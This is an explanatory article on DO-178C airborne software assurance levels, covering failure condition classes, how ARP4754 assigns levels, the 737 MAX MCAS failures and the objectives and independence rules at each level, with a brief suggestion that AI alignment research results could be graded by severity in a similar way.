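# Software assurance levels in DO-178C, and whether alignment research claims could be graded the same way

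## Airborne software certification and its five levels

DO-178C (*Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*) is the main document aviation authorities use to judge the software in civil aircraft. RTCA, an American standards body, publishes it jointly with the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment (EUROCAE), which issues the same text as ED-12C. It divides software into five levels, A to E. A program's level depends on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft and the people aboard. The more severe that effect, the more the developer has to show before an authority will approve the program.

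### How the document grew, and its legal standing

The first DO-178 came out in 1982 and revision A in 1985. Both sorted software into three grades, called Critical, Essential and Non-Essential in the original and Levels 1, 2 and 3 in revision A. Revision B introduced the five lettered levels in December 1992, after three years of work. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes revision B as a complete rewrite. The revision tied the levels to the worst possible effect of anomalous software behaviour and added tables that list what a developer must show at each level.

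Revision C took longer and changed less. A joint RTCA and EUROCAE committee worked on it from March 2005 to November 2011, under instructions to stay compatible with revision B unless there was a good reason not to. Some of the people involved thought this was a mistake. *DO-178C* (Brosgol and Comar, 2010), a conference talk from the tool vendor AdaCore, reproduces two of the complaints. Holloway, the same NASA researcher, wrote to the committee's mailing list in April 2005 that revision B was mostly prescriptive and that such standards were getting harder to justify on technical grounds. He preferred standards under which the developer argues directly that the product is safe. Martyn Thomas, of the software firm Praxis, went further that August, arguing that the link between how a system is developed and how it behaves is too weak to support any confidence in its safety.

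The committee kept the core text nearly intact. It put the new material into supplements on model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods (mathematical proof about programs), and into a standalone volume on when to trust software tools. So most of what engineers and regulators wrote about DO-178B still applies to DO-178C, and the FAA treats the levels of the two as consistent.

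No regulation requires manufacturers to use DO-178C. The FAA accepts it as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that airborne software complies with the airworthiness rules, in the advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which it still lists as active. However, a manufacturer that chooses this route must follow the circular in all applicable respects. The European regulator, EASA, takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), and adds that any alternative must give an equivalent level of software safety and that EASA must approve it product by product.

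Older versions also remain in use. Both regulators let a company keep using its revision B process for new software if, among other conditions, the process has no known deficiencies and has already produced certified software at the same level or higher, and the company doesn't claim to have satisfied DO-178C.

### Failure conditions and levels

A failure condition is the effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people aboard. Failure conditions fall into five classes, each corresponding to one software level. The systems in the table are only examples, since the same kind of equipment can fall into different classes on different aircraft.

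| Failure condition | Worst effect | Example of a system | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The aircraft cannot continue safe flight and landing; usually deaths and the loss of the aircraft | Fly-by-wire flight controls | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of occupants, or a crew too strained to do its job properly | Wheel-brake control that can fail without warning | B |
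| Major | A significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; discomfort, possibly injuries | Radio contact with air traffic control | C |
| Minor | A slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload; some inconvenience | Datalink for routine airline messages | D |
| No safety effect | None on the operation of the aircraft or the workload of the crew | Seat-back entertainment | E |

Engineers also call the software level a "design assurance level" or "development assurance level", usually shortened to DAL. At Level E, DO-178C doesn't require the developer to show anything. The system safety assessment, a separate process that comes before DO-178C, determines which level applies.

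### From requirements to executable code

Most of the work under DO-178C is turning a statement about the aircraft into machine instructions without losing or adding anything. Suppose, for example, that an airliner has to warn its pilots when they are about to land with the wheels up.

That need is a system requirement. It applies to the aircraft, and meeting it takes sensors, wiring and a horn as well as software. The engineers allocate part of the job to software, and the developer writes high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. For example, one might require the software to sound the horn within half a second whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet and any leg of the landing gear is not locked down.

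This is still too vague for a programmer, so low-level requirements specify details such as which input to read, how many successive readings must agree before the software accepts a change, and what to do when a sensor stops sending data. They should be detailed enough that someone can write the source code directly from them. The developer also describes the software architecture, which is how the program is divided into components. A compiler and linker then turn the source code into executable object code, which the developer loads onto the aircraft's computer.

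A trace is a recorded link between an item at one step and the items it came from or led to. Tracing down from a requirement should lead to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, so a forgotten requirement will have nothing linked below it. Tracing up from a piece of code should lead to a requirement that justifies it. Code without such a requirement is suspect, because nobody asked for it and it may do something that nobody has analysed. Brosgol and Comar associate tracing down with reliability (the system does what it is supposed to do) and tracing up with safety (it does nothing else).

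Some requirements, called derived requirements, do not trace to a parent requirement. In the example, a designer who knows that the sensor is noisy might add the rule that three readings must agree, even though the system requirement doesn't mention it. Waiting for three readings delays the horn, and the delay might affect safety. The developer therefore has to report derived high-level requirements to the people who carry out the safety assessment.

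### Objectives, activities and evidence

An objective is something the developer has to show, for example that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements. An activity is one way of showing it, such as a review in which an engineer compares the two sets of requirements. Evidence is any record the activity produces. DO-178C gives guidance on all three. The FAA expects a developer to satisfy every objective that applies at the software's level, but DO-178C allows the developer to substitute other activities if the authority approves.

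Holloway and Graydon showed how much freedom this gives when they rebuilt the reasoning of DO-178C as an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property. They kept as close to the original wording as they could and were surprised that the result contained almost no activities. They concluded that the activities in the document are only suggestions. Brosgol and Comar make a similar point about revision B, under which developers could choose their own programming language, design notation and development process.

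The evidence is called life cycle data. It includes the plans, requirements, design, code, test cases and results, trace data, problem reports, and records of which version of everything is current. The developer submits a small part to the authority and keeps the rest available on request. A report that the tests passed is not enough on its own. To show that the executable code complies with its high-level requirements, for example, a developer needs the test cases and procedures, the results, and the trace data that connects them to the requirements.

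Certification requires extensive records of the development process, even though the finished program is available to examine. Gérard Ladier of Airbus gave the standard reason at a 2003 conference, in remarks that Brosgol and Comar quote: nobody can feasibly determine how many errors remain in a finished system, so assurance has to come from the way people developed it. The computer scientist John Rushby described this reasoning more critically in 2006: "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried".

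DO-178C also has a gap in its reasoning, which Holloway and Graydon found at Level D, the lowest level with any objectives. Three objectives there concern whether the high-level requirements faithfully refine the system requirements. The developer shows that they comply, that they are accurate and consistent, and that they trace. Holloway and Graydon found no explanation of why these three are enough, and no definition of "accurate", in DO-178C or its companion volume of supporting information, so at that step of their assurance case they could only assert that the three suffice. The objectives presumably record what experienced engineers could agree on. That may be a good basis for a standard, but it isn't a derivation, so the list is hard to carry over to another field by argument alone.

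### The four reviews

An authority cannot read all the life cycle data of an airliner, so its reviewers sample it. A reviewer might pick one system requirement and trace it through the software requirements, the design, the source code and the object code to the test results. If a link is missing, or if the evidence does not show that the software meets an objective, the reviewer records a "finding". In its instructions to staff, the FAA (2003) distinguished a finding from an "observation", a possible improvement to the process that the developer need not act on before approval.

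The same instructions set out four reviews, which the industry calls stages of involvement, or SOI:

1. The planning review (SOI #1) takes place when most of the plans and standards are complete. The reviewers ask whether the plans would satisfy every applicable objective if the developer kept to them, and they look at the safety assessment and the software level.
2. The development review (SOI #2) takes place when a representative portion of the requirements, design and code is complete, typically at least half. The reviewers check that the developer is in fact following the plans.
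3. The verification review (SOI #3) waits for a similar portion of the testing and other verification data. By now the question is whether the tests cover the requirements and the structure of the code.
4. The final certification review (SOI #4) comes after the last build, when verification is complete and the software is ready for approval as part of the system.

The timing of the second and third reviews matters because a reviewer who arrives halfway through can still get a bad practice changed before the developer repeats it through the rest of the project. If reviewers saw only the finished package, they would have to either reject years of work or find reasons to accept it.

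The number of reviews was never fixed at four. Even in 2003 the FAA noted that some projects might combine reviews and others might need more. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) deleted the detailed four-stage text in April 2017 "to allow flexibility in conducting software reviews". Its replacement, the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), bases the "scope and number of software reviews, if any" on several factors, including the software level, the size and novelty of the product and the applicant's experience. The level therefore influences how closely the authority reviews the software, as well as determining what the developer must show. The old review names remained in use after the deletion, and Rapita Systems' *DO-178C* (2022), a guide from an engineering vendor, still calls the last review SOI #4.

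### Correct software and safe software

In the landing-gear example, suppose the system requirement itself gives the wrong height for the warning, 50 feet instead of 500. The developer writes high-level requirements that match it, code that matches those requirements, and tests that all pass. Every trace is in order. The software correctly implements the system requirement, but the horn sounds too late for the pilots to respond.

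DO-178C offers little protection against this kind of error, and its drafters did not intend it to. In the reconstruction by Holloway and Graydon, the case for accepting Level D software rests on the claims that the high-level requirements faithfully refine the system requirements and that the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements. Both claims are necessary because a program can satisfy its high-level requirements and still fail at its intended function if those requirements misrepresent what the system needed. Since both claims are about correctness, concluding that the software is acceptably safe also requires assuming that an effective system safety assessment is running alongside, and that it has identified the hazards and ensured that the system requirements address them. DO-178C itself leaves out safety analysis. Holloway and Graydon included the assumption explicitly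 in their diagrams, partly so that readers would not equate correctness with safety.

In this arrangement, one process determines how bad an error would be, and another produces evidence to match that severity. The approach has begun to interest people outside aviation who must decide how carefully to check AI alignment research, the study of whether AI systems behave as their developers intend. AI systems now do much of that research, and nobody can check every result with the same care. One possible way to decide which results deserve the most checking is to assign each a level based on the consequences of its being wrong.

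## Assigning a level from the severity of failure

Engineers determine the software level through the system safety assessment, working from the whole aircraft down to individual pieces of software. They list the functions the aircraft has to perform, ask what would happen if each one stopped or worked wrongly, and classify the result by its severity. They use that classification to give the function a level, then use the function's level to assign levels to the hardware and software that carry it out.

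For large airliners, the main American guidance on this work is the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024). It explains how a manufacturer can show that aircraft systems comply with the airworthiness rules, and its use is voluntary. For detailed methods, the FAA points applicants to two documents from the standards body SAE International: ARP4754 (currently revision B), on developing aircraft and systems, and ARP4761 (currently revision A), on safety assessment. The European edition of ARP4754B is ED-79B (December 2023), and EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) treats the two as equivalent.

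### The functional hazard assessment

A function is something the aircraft is meant to do, whatever equipment does it. "Slow the aircraft on the runway" is a function, and the brakes, spoilers and thrust reversers all contribute to it. Engineers can therefore begin a functional hazard assessment before anyone has chosen the equipment. The FAA wants the assessment done early because the results affect the design, and wants the applicant to update it as the design develops.

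For each function, the engineers consider at least two kinds of failure. The function may be lost, or it may keep running but do the wrong thing. They also consider the phase of flight in which the failure happens, whether the crew would notice, and what the crew could do about it.

In the landing-gear example, suppose one leg fails to lock and the horn stays silent. The crew may land on a leg that collapses. The FAA classifies the loss of a failure warning as major unless the applicant can show otherwise. If the original failure and the missing warning would be catastrophic together, the applicant must also show that the combination is extremely improbable. The horn could also sound when all the legs are locked. A false alarm close to the ground might lead the crew to abandon a good landing, so this failure needs its own entry and class.

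The class depends on the effect of a failure, not on whether regulations require the equipment. Losing a required transponder may have only a minor effect, while a misbehaving autopilot, which no regulation requires, can be catastrophic. Complicated software doesn't necessarily make the assessment complicated. A system that predicts windshear may contain a lot of difficult code, but the FAA notes that its potential failures amount to false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction.

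Combinations of failures are harder to classify. Two failures that are each minor or major may be hazardous or catastrophic together, for instance if one disables an instrument and the other disables the means of checking it. The engineers therefore have to compare functions across systems, including systems from different suppliers. The FAA describes the identification and classing of failure conditions as "necessarily qualitative", so this step and all the later ones depend on the engineers' judgement.

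### From the function to the software

Once engineers have classified a failure condition, they assign the function the corresponding level, called the function development assurance level. They then assign a level to each item (a defined piece of hardware or software) that helps carry out the function. A software item's level is the software level that DO-178C uses.

A single program that carries out a whole function with nothing to check it takes the function's level. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) calls this the single-channel design. A program that serves several functions takes the level of the most demanding one, so a Level D maintenance feature that shares code with a Level A control function can end up at Level A.

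### Probability targets, and what they apply to

Severity also determines how often a failure condition may occur. These are the targets for large aircraft:

| Failure condition | Required likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |
| Hazardous | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Major | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
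| Minor | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less; the applicant need not calculate it |
| No safety effect | No requirement | None |

The average is the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur over the life of every aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. For example, a fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 60,000 hours would fly 60 million hours in total. At 10⁻⁵ per hour, a major condition would occur about 600 times across the fleet, or less than once per aircraft. At 10⁻⁷, a hazardous condition would occur about six times. At 10⁻⁹, the expected number of catastrophic events is 0.06, so the fleet would probably retire without one. These results fit the FAA's verbal definitions, such as that of "extremely improbable", which means not anticipated to occur during the operational life of all aircraft of the type.

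The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. It concluded that such accidents should happen less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible hazard was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them:

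10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

Neither the tenth nor the hundred was measured precisely. The FAA keeps the value because aircraft designed under this guidance have had an acceptable safety record, and it says the targets are not its goals for accident rates.

The targets apply to failure conditions, not software levels, but targets and levels often appear side by side because both depend on the same severity classes. For example, Curtiss-Wright's *Overcoming the DO 254 DAL A Challenge* (2023), a supplier's presentation about electronic hardware, prints a failure probability based on 10⁻⁹ per flight hour directly under the heading for Level A. A sample hazard table in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) has "Catastrophic (A)" in one column and 1.0E-9 in the next, although the text then distinguishes following a development process that suits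 the level from calculating a probability of failure. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) separates them from the start, treating the level as the rigour of the development work and any probability as a separate safety requirement.

The distinction matters because hardware and software fail differently. A hardware part fails at random, and engineers can estimate how often from similar parts already in service. Software doesn't wear out. An error in a program is in every copy from the first day, and it appears whenever the inputs trigger it. The FAA restricts its numbers to what it calls "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. For errors in complex systems, it relies on development assurance, the planned work of finding and correcting mistakes, and DO-178C covers the software part. Level A doesn't establish that software fails less than once in a billion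 hours, although the vendor tables can be read that way, and no feasible amount of testing could establish it.

Even for hardware, a low probability of failure isn't enough, because no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe. Designers have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight. The only exceptions are failures so implausible that any experienced person would dismiss them.

### How architecture can lower a level

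The single-failure rule encourages designers to build systems in which two things must go wrong before the aircraft is lost. If an error in one program can't cause the catastrophe by itself, that program arguably needs less assurance.

ARP4754 handles this through the functional failure set, which is the group of functions or items whose misbehaviour together leads to the failure condition. The definition appears in slides from the FAA Software & AEH Conference's *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008), which describe the method while SAE was still revising it. For a catastrophic condition that needs errors in two independent members, the 2010 revision, ARP4754A, gave the developer two options:

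| Option | One member | The other member |
|---|---|---|
| First | Level A | No lower than Level C |
| Second | Level B | Level B |

Fenn and colleagues give two examples of the first option. A monitor at Level A can guard a more complex function at Level C, or a main system at Level A can have a backup at Level C. Under either option, each member must still meet at least the level that its own misbehaviour would require. For example, if a false alarm from the monitor would be hazardous by itself, the monitor must be at least Level B.

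The options are a convention based on engineering judgement. No calculation shows that A with C is as good as B with B, since levels don't carry failure rates to multiply. AFuzion's *ARP4754A 🡢 ARP4754B*, a guide from a training consultancy, lists changes to level assignment among the updates in ARP4754B, so the 2010 table may not hold in every detail under the newer edition.

Both options require the two members to be independent. They should have different requirements, so that a mistake in one set doesn't affect both members, and different people should develop them in different ways, so that they don't share a design or coding error.

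### A worked example

Suppose a computer moves an airliner's rudder automatically. If the computer stops working, the pilots use the pedals and their workload rises, which is a major failure condition. If it drives the rudder hard over just after take-off, the crew may lose the aircraft, which is catastrophic. If there is only one computer and nothing checks its commands, its software is Level A. The design would also fail the single-failure rule, because one broken chip could produce the wrong command.

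The designers therefore add a monitor, a second computer with its own sensor and power supply. It works out roughly where the rudder should be and disconnects the first computer if the rudder strays too far from that position. A wrong command is now catastrophic only if the monitor has failed as well. If the monitor disconnects the first computer, whether because of an error or for no reason, the pilots use the pedals. The developer can build the monitor to Level A and the complex rudder software to Level C, which confines the most expensive work to the smaller program, or build both to Level B.

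The hardware still has to meet the probability target. Say that the first computer's hardware produces a wrong command once in 100,000 hours, and that the monitor's hardware fails silently once in a million hours. If mechanics test the monitor every 100 hours, the chance that it is already dead when the crew needs it is at most 10⁻⁶ × 100, or 10⁻⁴. The combined rate is then:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

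The FAA uses the same pair of values to illustrate a design that just meets the target. Because the monitor's failure can stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer also has to show that adding more redundancy would be impractical, that the chance of the hidden failure is no more than 1 in 1,000, and that the catastrophe would still be remote once the hidden failure had happened. The European rule in EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* contains the same conditions.

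Now suppose someone saves weight by removing the monitor's sensor, so that both computers read the same one. The sensor gives a false reading once in a million hours. The reading shows the aircraft swinging to the left, so the first computer pushes the rudder hard over to correct it. The monitor receives the same false reading, calculates the same rudder position, and lets the command through. The catastrophe now happens about once in a million hours, a thousand times more often than the target allows.

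The designers need a second sensor, because a better one wouldn't fix the design. The FAA doesn't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and it counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Raising both programs to Level A wouldn't help either, since both already meet their requirements.

Shared causes can also arise during development. If both teams receive a system requirement with the wrong rudder limit, both may build the mistake into their programs. If both programs use the same library of mathematical routines, one error in the library can disable the function and its guard together. In that case the library doesn't qualify for the reduction and has to be Level A. Engineers look for these shared causes through common mode analysis, which covers errors in specification, design, manufacture,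 installation and maintenance.

The monitor also has to detect wrong outputs. Fenn and colleagues examined this pattern for functions that use machine learning, and doubted that a simple range check on the output would always be enough to determine whether it was safe in context. A more complex monitor might catch more errors, but it would be harder to verify, and the monitor was assigned Level A because it was simple.

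### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from one sensor.

Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When a sensor indicated a high angle in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down.

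In its hazard assessment, Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, on the assumption that pilots would notice the movement within seconds and counter it with the control column and trim switches, and that they could cut power to the stabiliser if it kept moving. The US House transportation committee's final report of September 2020 highlighted Boeing's own finding that the result could be catastrophic if pilots took more than ten seconds to respond. Pilots might also have to deal with other problems in that time.

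The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in September 2019 that Boeing had not tested this assumption under realistic conditions. In the simulator, Boeing's engineers had moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated the faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the sensor also set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and the crews faced warnings about airspeed and altitude. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, added in October 2019 that MCAS had never moved the stabiliser through its full travel in the simulator tests, and that repeated activations should have led Boeing to reconsider the effects.

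During development, Boeing had also extended MCAS from high speeds to low speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the stabiliser from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of international regulators convened by the FAA, reported in October 2019 that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function and had not been kept up to date with the changes.

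Boeing was allowed to rely on a single sensor because it had classed an unwanted activation as major. Had it classed the activation as catastrophic, the design would have been unacceptable, because one failed sensor could cause it. The KNKT concluded that, given the mistaken assumptions about the crew, reliance on one sensor had met the certification requirements.

Most of the design faults were therefore in the safety assessment and the requirements it produced: the assumed pilot response, the incomplete simulator tests, the failure to reassess MCAS after its authority grew, and the decision to trust one sensor. None of these investigations traced the accidents to MCAS code that departed from its requirements. The code received a high angle-of-attack reading and moved the stabiliser, as Boeing had specified. A higher software level would have brought more checking that the code matched its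 specification, which it already did. Holloway and Graydon's assumption that the safety assessment is effective was false for the MAX.

The one real software fault was in the cockpit displays. Boeing required them to alert the pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the software did so only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and postponed the correction. The KNKT listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air accident, partly because the alert could have helped mechanics find the faulty sensor. Maintenance also contributed, since a repair shop had sent out that sensor with an error of about 21 degrees.

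Boeing's redesign, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares both sensors and disables MCAS when they disagree. MCAS now activates only once for each high-angle event, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

The following month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA cites section 115 of the Act as one reason for revising its circular, which now emphasises clear documentation of failure modes and of how quickly pilots respond to them. An applicant that relies on crew action should verify that the warning appears, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. It should also consider what happens if pilots act late or not at all. The applicant must also account for the number of simultaneous failure conditions, which is directly relevant to the alarms that Boeing left out of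 the simulator.

The circular accompanied a broader rule, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which standardised the criteria for assessing systems on large aircraft. FAA working groups had been preparing parts of the rule since long before the MAX crashes, so it was not wholly a response to them. Aviation Daily's *New FAA Safety Rules Address Long-Standing NTSB Concerns* (2024) links the rule to four recommendations from three accident investigations.

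The new guidance would make it harder to repeat Boeing's assumption without evidence. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to assign a probability to crew error. If specialists judge that pilots will recognise a failure and can deal with it without excessive workload, the analysis may assume that the pilots take the corrective action. If that judgement is wrong, the failure could still be classed too low, and the ban on single failures would again not apply.

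## What each level requires, and who may check it

After the safety assessment sets the software level, the developer looks up that level's requirements in Annex A of DO-178C. The annex has ten tables that list the objectives and show which levels each one applies to. Level A has 71 objectives, Level B has 69, Level C has 62, Level D has 26 and Level E has none.

By these totals, the largest increase is from Level D to Level C, and Level A has only slightly more objectives than Level B. Levels A and B differ mostly in which objectives require independence, meaning that the person who verifies an item can't be the person who produced it.

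### The objectives, level by level

| Annex A table | Subject | D | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-1 | Planning | 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| A-2 | Development | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| A-3 | Verifying the high-level requirements | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| A-4 | Verifying the design | 1 | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| A-5 | Verifying the code and its integration | 1 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| A-6 | Testing the executable code | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
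| A-7 | Verifying the tests and their coverage | 1 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| A-8 | Configuration management | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A-9 | Quality assurance | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A-10 | Certification liaison | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | Total | 26 | 62 | 69 | 71 |

Tables A-3 to A-7 list 9 verification objectives for Level D, 34 for Level C, 41 for Level B and 43 for Level A. *Beyond Tradition* (Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar, 2023), a study of agile methods under DO-178C, gives the same figures.

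At Level D the developer has to show very little about the inside of the program. Three objectives cover how faithfully the high-level requirements refine the system requirements. Tests must also show that the executable code meets the high-level requirements, handles abnormal inputs, and works on the computer used in flight. Rapita Systems says robustness testing, which uses abnormal inputs, starts at Level C, but Holloway and Graydon found it at Level D for the high-level requirements. Level C extends it to the low-level requirements.

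Even at Level D, the developer also has to describe the software architecture, because it defines any partitioning. Partitioning separates programs that share a computer so that a fault in one can't disturb another. The developer has to confirm that this separation holds. Another objective requires parameter data items to be correct and complete. These are files, such as configuration tables, that change a program's behavior without changing its code.

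According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, revision C removed producing low-level requirements and source code from the objectives that revision B set for Level D. Programmers still write source code at this level. EASA likewise leaves the source code and the design description out of the approved type design data for Level D.

Half of the 26 objectives concern how the project is run. Six of them cover configuration management, which means tracking every version of every item, and they apply at all four levels. Holloway and Graydon explain that without them, for example, someone could find a problem and then lose track of it, or a newer compiler could produce slightly different code and prevent the developer from rebuilding a program exactly. Certification liaison, which is also the same at every level, means agreeing with the authority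 on how to comply and then supplying the evidence.

Level C adds 36 objectives, most of which concern the program's internals. The developer must now produce low-level requirements and source code. Reviewers check whether the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones, whether the architecture is consistent, and whether the code follows the low-level requirements and the architecture. The project needs written standards for requirements, design and code, and the work must follow them. Reviewers also check the accuracy of algorithms, especially near discontinuities. In the landing-gear example, they would check how the horn behaves when the height reading hovers around 500 feet.

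Level C also requires more testing. The tests must cover the low-level requirements, and the developer must check that the tests are correct and explain any unexpected results. Structural coverage also begins at this level, so the tests must run every statement in the code and exercise the ways components pass data and control to one another.

Level B adds seven objectives to those of Level C. Three require the high-level requirements, the low-level requirements and the architecture to be compatible with the target computer. A requirement to sound the horn within half a second, for instance, can't be met if the processor is too slow. Three more require the low-level requirements, the architecture and the source code to be verifiable, which Level C requires only of the high-level requirements. The seventh is decision coverage, a stricter measure of how thoroughly the tests exercised the code.

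Level A adds only two objectives to those for Level B. One is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which shows that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome on its own. The other covers compiled code that cannot be traced to the source code. A compiler may insert instructions, such as array bounds checks, that tests judged only against the source code could miss.

Holloway and Graydon treat every difference between Levels A and B as a matter of confidence. In their assurance case, the main argument for Level A software is the Level B argument with more reason to believe the evidence. For most of the objectives, they could find no stated reason why the objective first applies at a particular level. The revision committee's terms of reference, which *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) reproduces, had included documenting a rationale for each objective.

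### What the totals miss

The total number of objectives is a poor guide to the amount of work, because objectives differ greatly in size. Achieving MC/DC on a large program can take months, yet it counts as one objective, the same as confirming that the plans agree with one another.

The totals also depend on how the committee divided the text. Revision B had 66 objectives at Level A, five fewer than revision C. The FAA's list of changes accounts for all five. Two concern parameter data items, and one concerns extra code from the compiler, an objective that revision B's text implied but its tables omitted. The other two are in quality assurance, and one of those exists only because the committee split an existing objective in two. Revision C emphasises that developers shouldn't use the tables as a checklist without reading the rest of the document.

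The levels also differ in how strictly records are controlled, which the totals don't show. DO-178C assigns each kind of record to one of two control categories. Under the stricter category, changes to a record must go through formal problem reporting and review. Under the lighter one, the developer mainly has to identify each version, keep it, and protect it from unauthorised changes. Test procedures fall under strict control at Levels A and B and light control at C and D. Holloway and Graydon count this among the main differences between Levels C and B. They also found that the tables contradict each other about trace data at Level C, and suggest applying the stricter category wherever the tables conflict.

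### What independence means

DO-178C defines independence as a separation of responsibilities that ensures objective evaluation. For verification, this means someone other than the item's developer verifies it, although a tool may replace the human check. For quality assurance, it also means having the authority to ensure corrective action. The definition's wording is the same in DO-178B.

Much of the detail on independence is in a discussion paper in DO-248C, the companion volume of supporting information. *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper from LDRA, which sells verification tools, summarises it. The purpose of independence is to stop a single misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification. The verifier doesn't have to work for another company or report to a different manager. LDRA recommends a separate verification team, which is common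 but more than the definition requires.

The discussion paper requires someone other than the programmer to write the tests based on low-level requirements. For example, landing-gear software might be required to ignore a reading until it has repeated three times. The programmer might take this to mean three readings in all, when the designer meant one reading and three repeats. If the programmer also wrote the test, they would probably repeat the same misreading in it, and the test would pass. A second person might read the requirement differently, and the test would then fail and expose the ambiguity.

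The paper allows either the designer or the programmer to write tests from high-level requirements. The reason it gives is that developing these requirements is usually more collaborative, so one person's misreading is presumably less likely to go uncorrected.

These rules apply to each item, not to a person's job. Read literally, they would let two engineers check each other's work throughout a project, with a third person responsible for quality assurance. They don't require the verifier to have a different background or use a different method, and they don't stop the verifier from discussing the requirement with its author beforehand. The value of the second opinion therefore depends a good deal on how the company organises the work.

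### What a second person has to check

At Level C, the developer may verify all of the software. Level B requires independence from the developer for 13 verification objectives, which Holloway and Graydon list, and Level A requires it for 12 more.

| Subject | Independent from Level B | Independent only at Level A |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | Compliance with system requirements; accuracy and consistency; accuracy of algorithms | None |
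| Design | Compliance of low-level requirements; their accuracy and consistency; accuracy of algorithms | Architecture's compatibility with high-level requirements; its consistency; integrity of partitioning |
| Code and data | Code's compliance with low-level requirements; correctness of parameter data files; verification of those files | Code's compliance with the architecture; its accuracy and consistency |
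| Testing | Executable code's compliance with low-level requirements | Its robustness against low-level requirements |
| Tests and coverage | Statement coverage; decision coverage; coverage of data and control coupling | Correctness of test procedures; correctness of results; coverage of high-level requirements; coverage of low-level requirements; MC/DC; extra compiled code |

Only two of the 12 additions at Level A are new objectives. The other ten already apply at Level B, where the person who produced the item may verify it. For example, a tester at Level B can write a test procedure and then confirm that it is correct, but at Level A a second person has to confirm it (last row of the table).

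Level B is similar. Twelve of its 13 independently checked verification objectives also apply at Level C, and only decision coverage is new. The steps from C to B and from B to A therefore both add more independent checking than new objectives.

Even at Level A, 18 of the 43 verification objectives don't require independence. They include traceability, conformity to standards, compatibility with the target computer and, more surprisingly, testing the executable code against its high-level requirements. This last exemption is in line with the discussion paper's looser rule about who may write those tests. At Level A, a second person must still check the test procedures, the results and the coverage of the requirements, which gives some protection.

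Published counts of independent objectives disagree. One widely copied set gives 30, 18, 5 and 2 for Levels A to D, while Rapita Systems gives 33, 21, 8 and 5. The annex supports the lower set, provided that quality assurance is included:

| Objectives with independence | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 25 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Quality assurance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Total from the annex | 30 | 18 | 5 | 2 |
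| Rapita Systems' figure | 33 | 21 | 8 | 5 |

The difference is three at every level. Rapita Systems doesn't break its figures down, but the difference probably comes from certification liaison, the only group with exactly three objectives at every level. Those three don't require independence. LDRA lists independent objectives only in tables A-3 to A-7 and A-9, not in the liaison table, A-10.

Quality assurance is therefore the only independent work at Levels C and D. At Level D, quality assurance staff check that the developer followed the approved plans, and they carry out a final conformity review to confirm, among other things, that the records are complete and that someone can rebuild the program from them. Neither task requires them to judge whether the software is correct, and nobody else independent has to do so.

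### When a tool replaces the reviewer

A developer can satisfy an independent objective without a second engineer if a suitable tool does the checking. For example, a programmer could run an analysis tool on her own code to confirm that it conforms to the coding standard. Her assumptions about what she meant to write don't affect the tool's results. But the tool may have errors, so the developer has to show that it can be trusted, which is called tool qualification.

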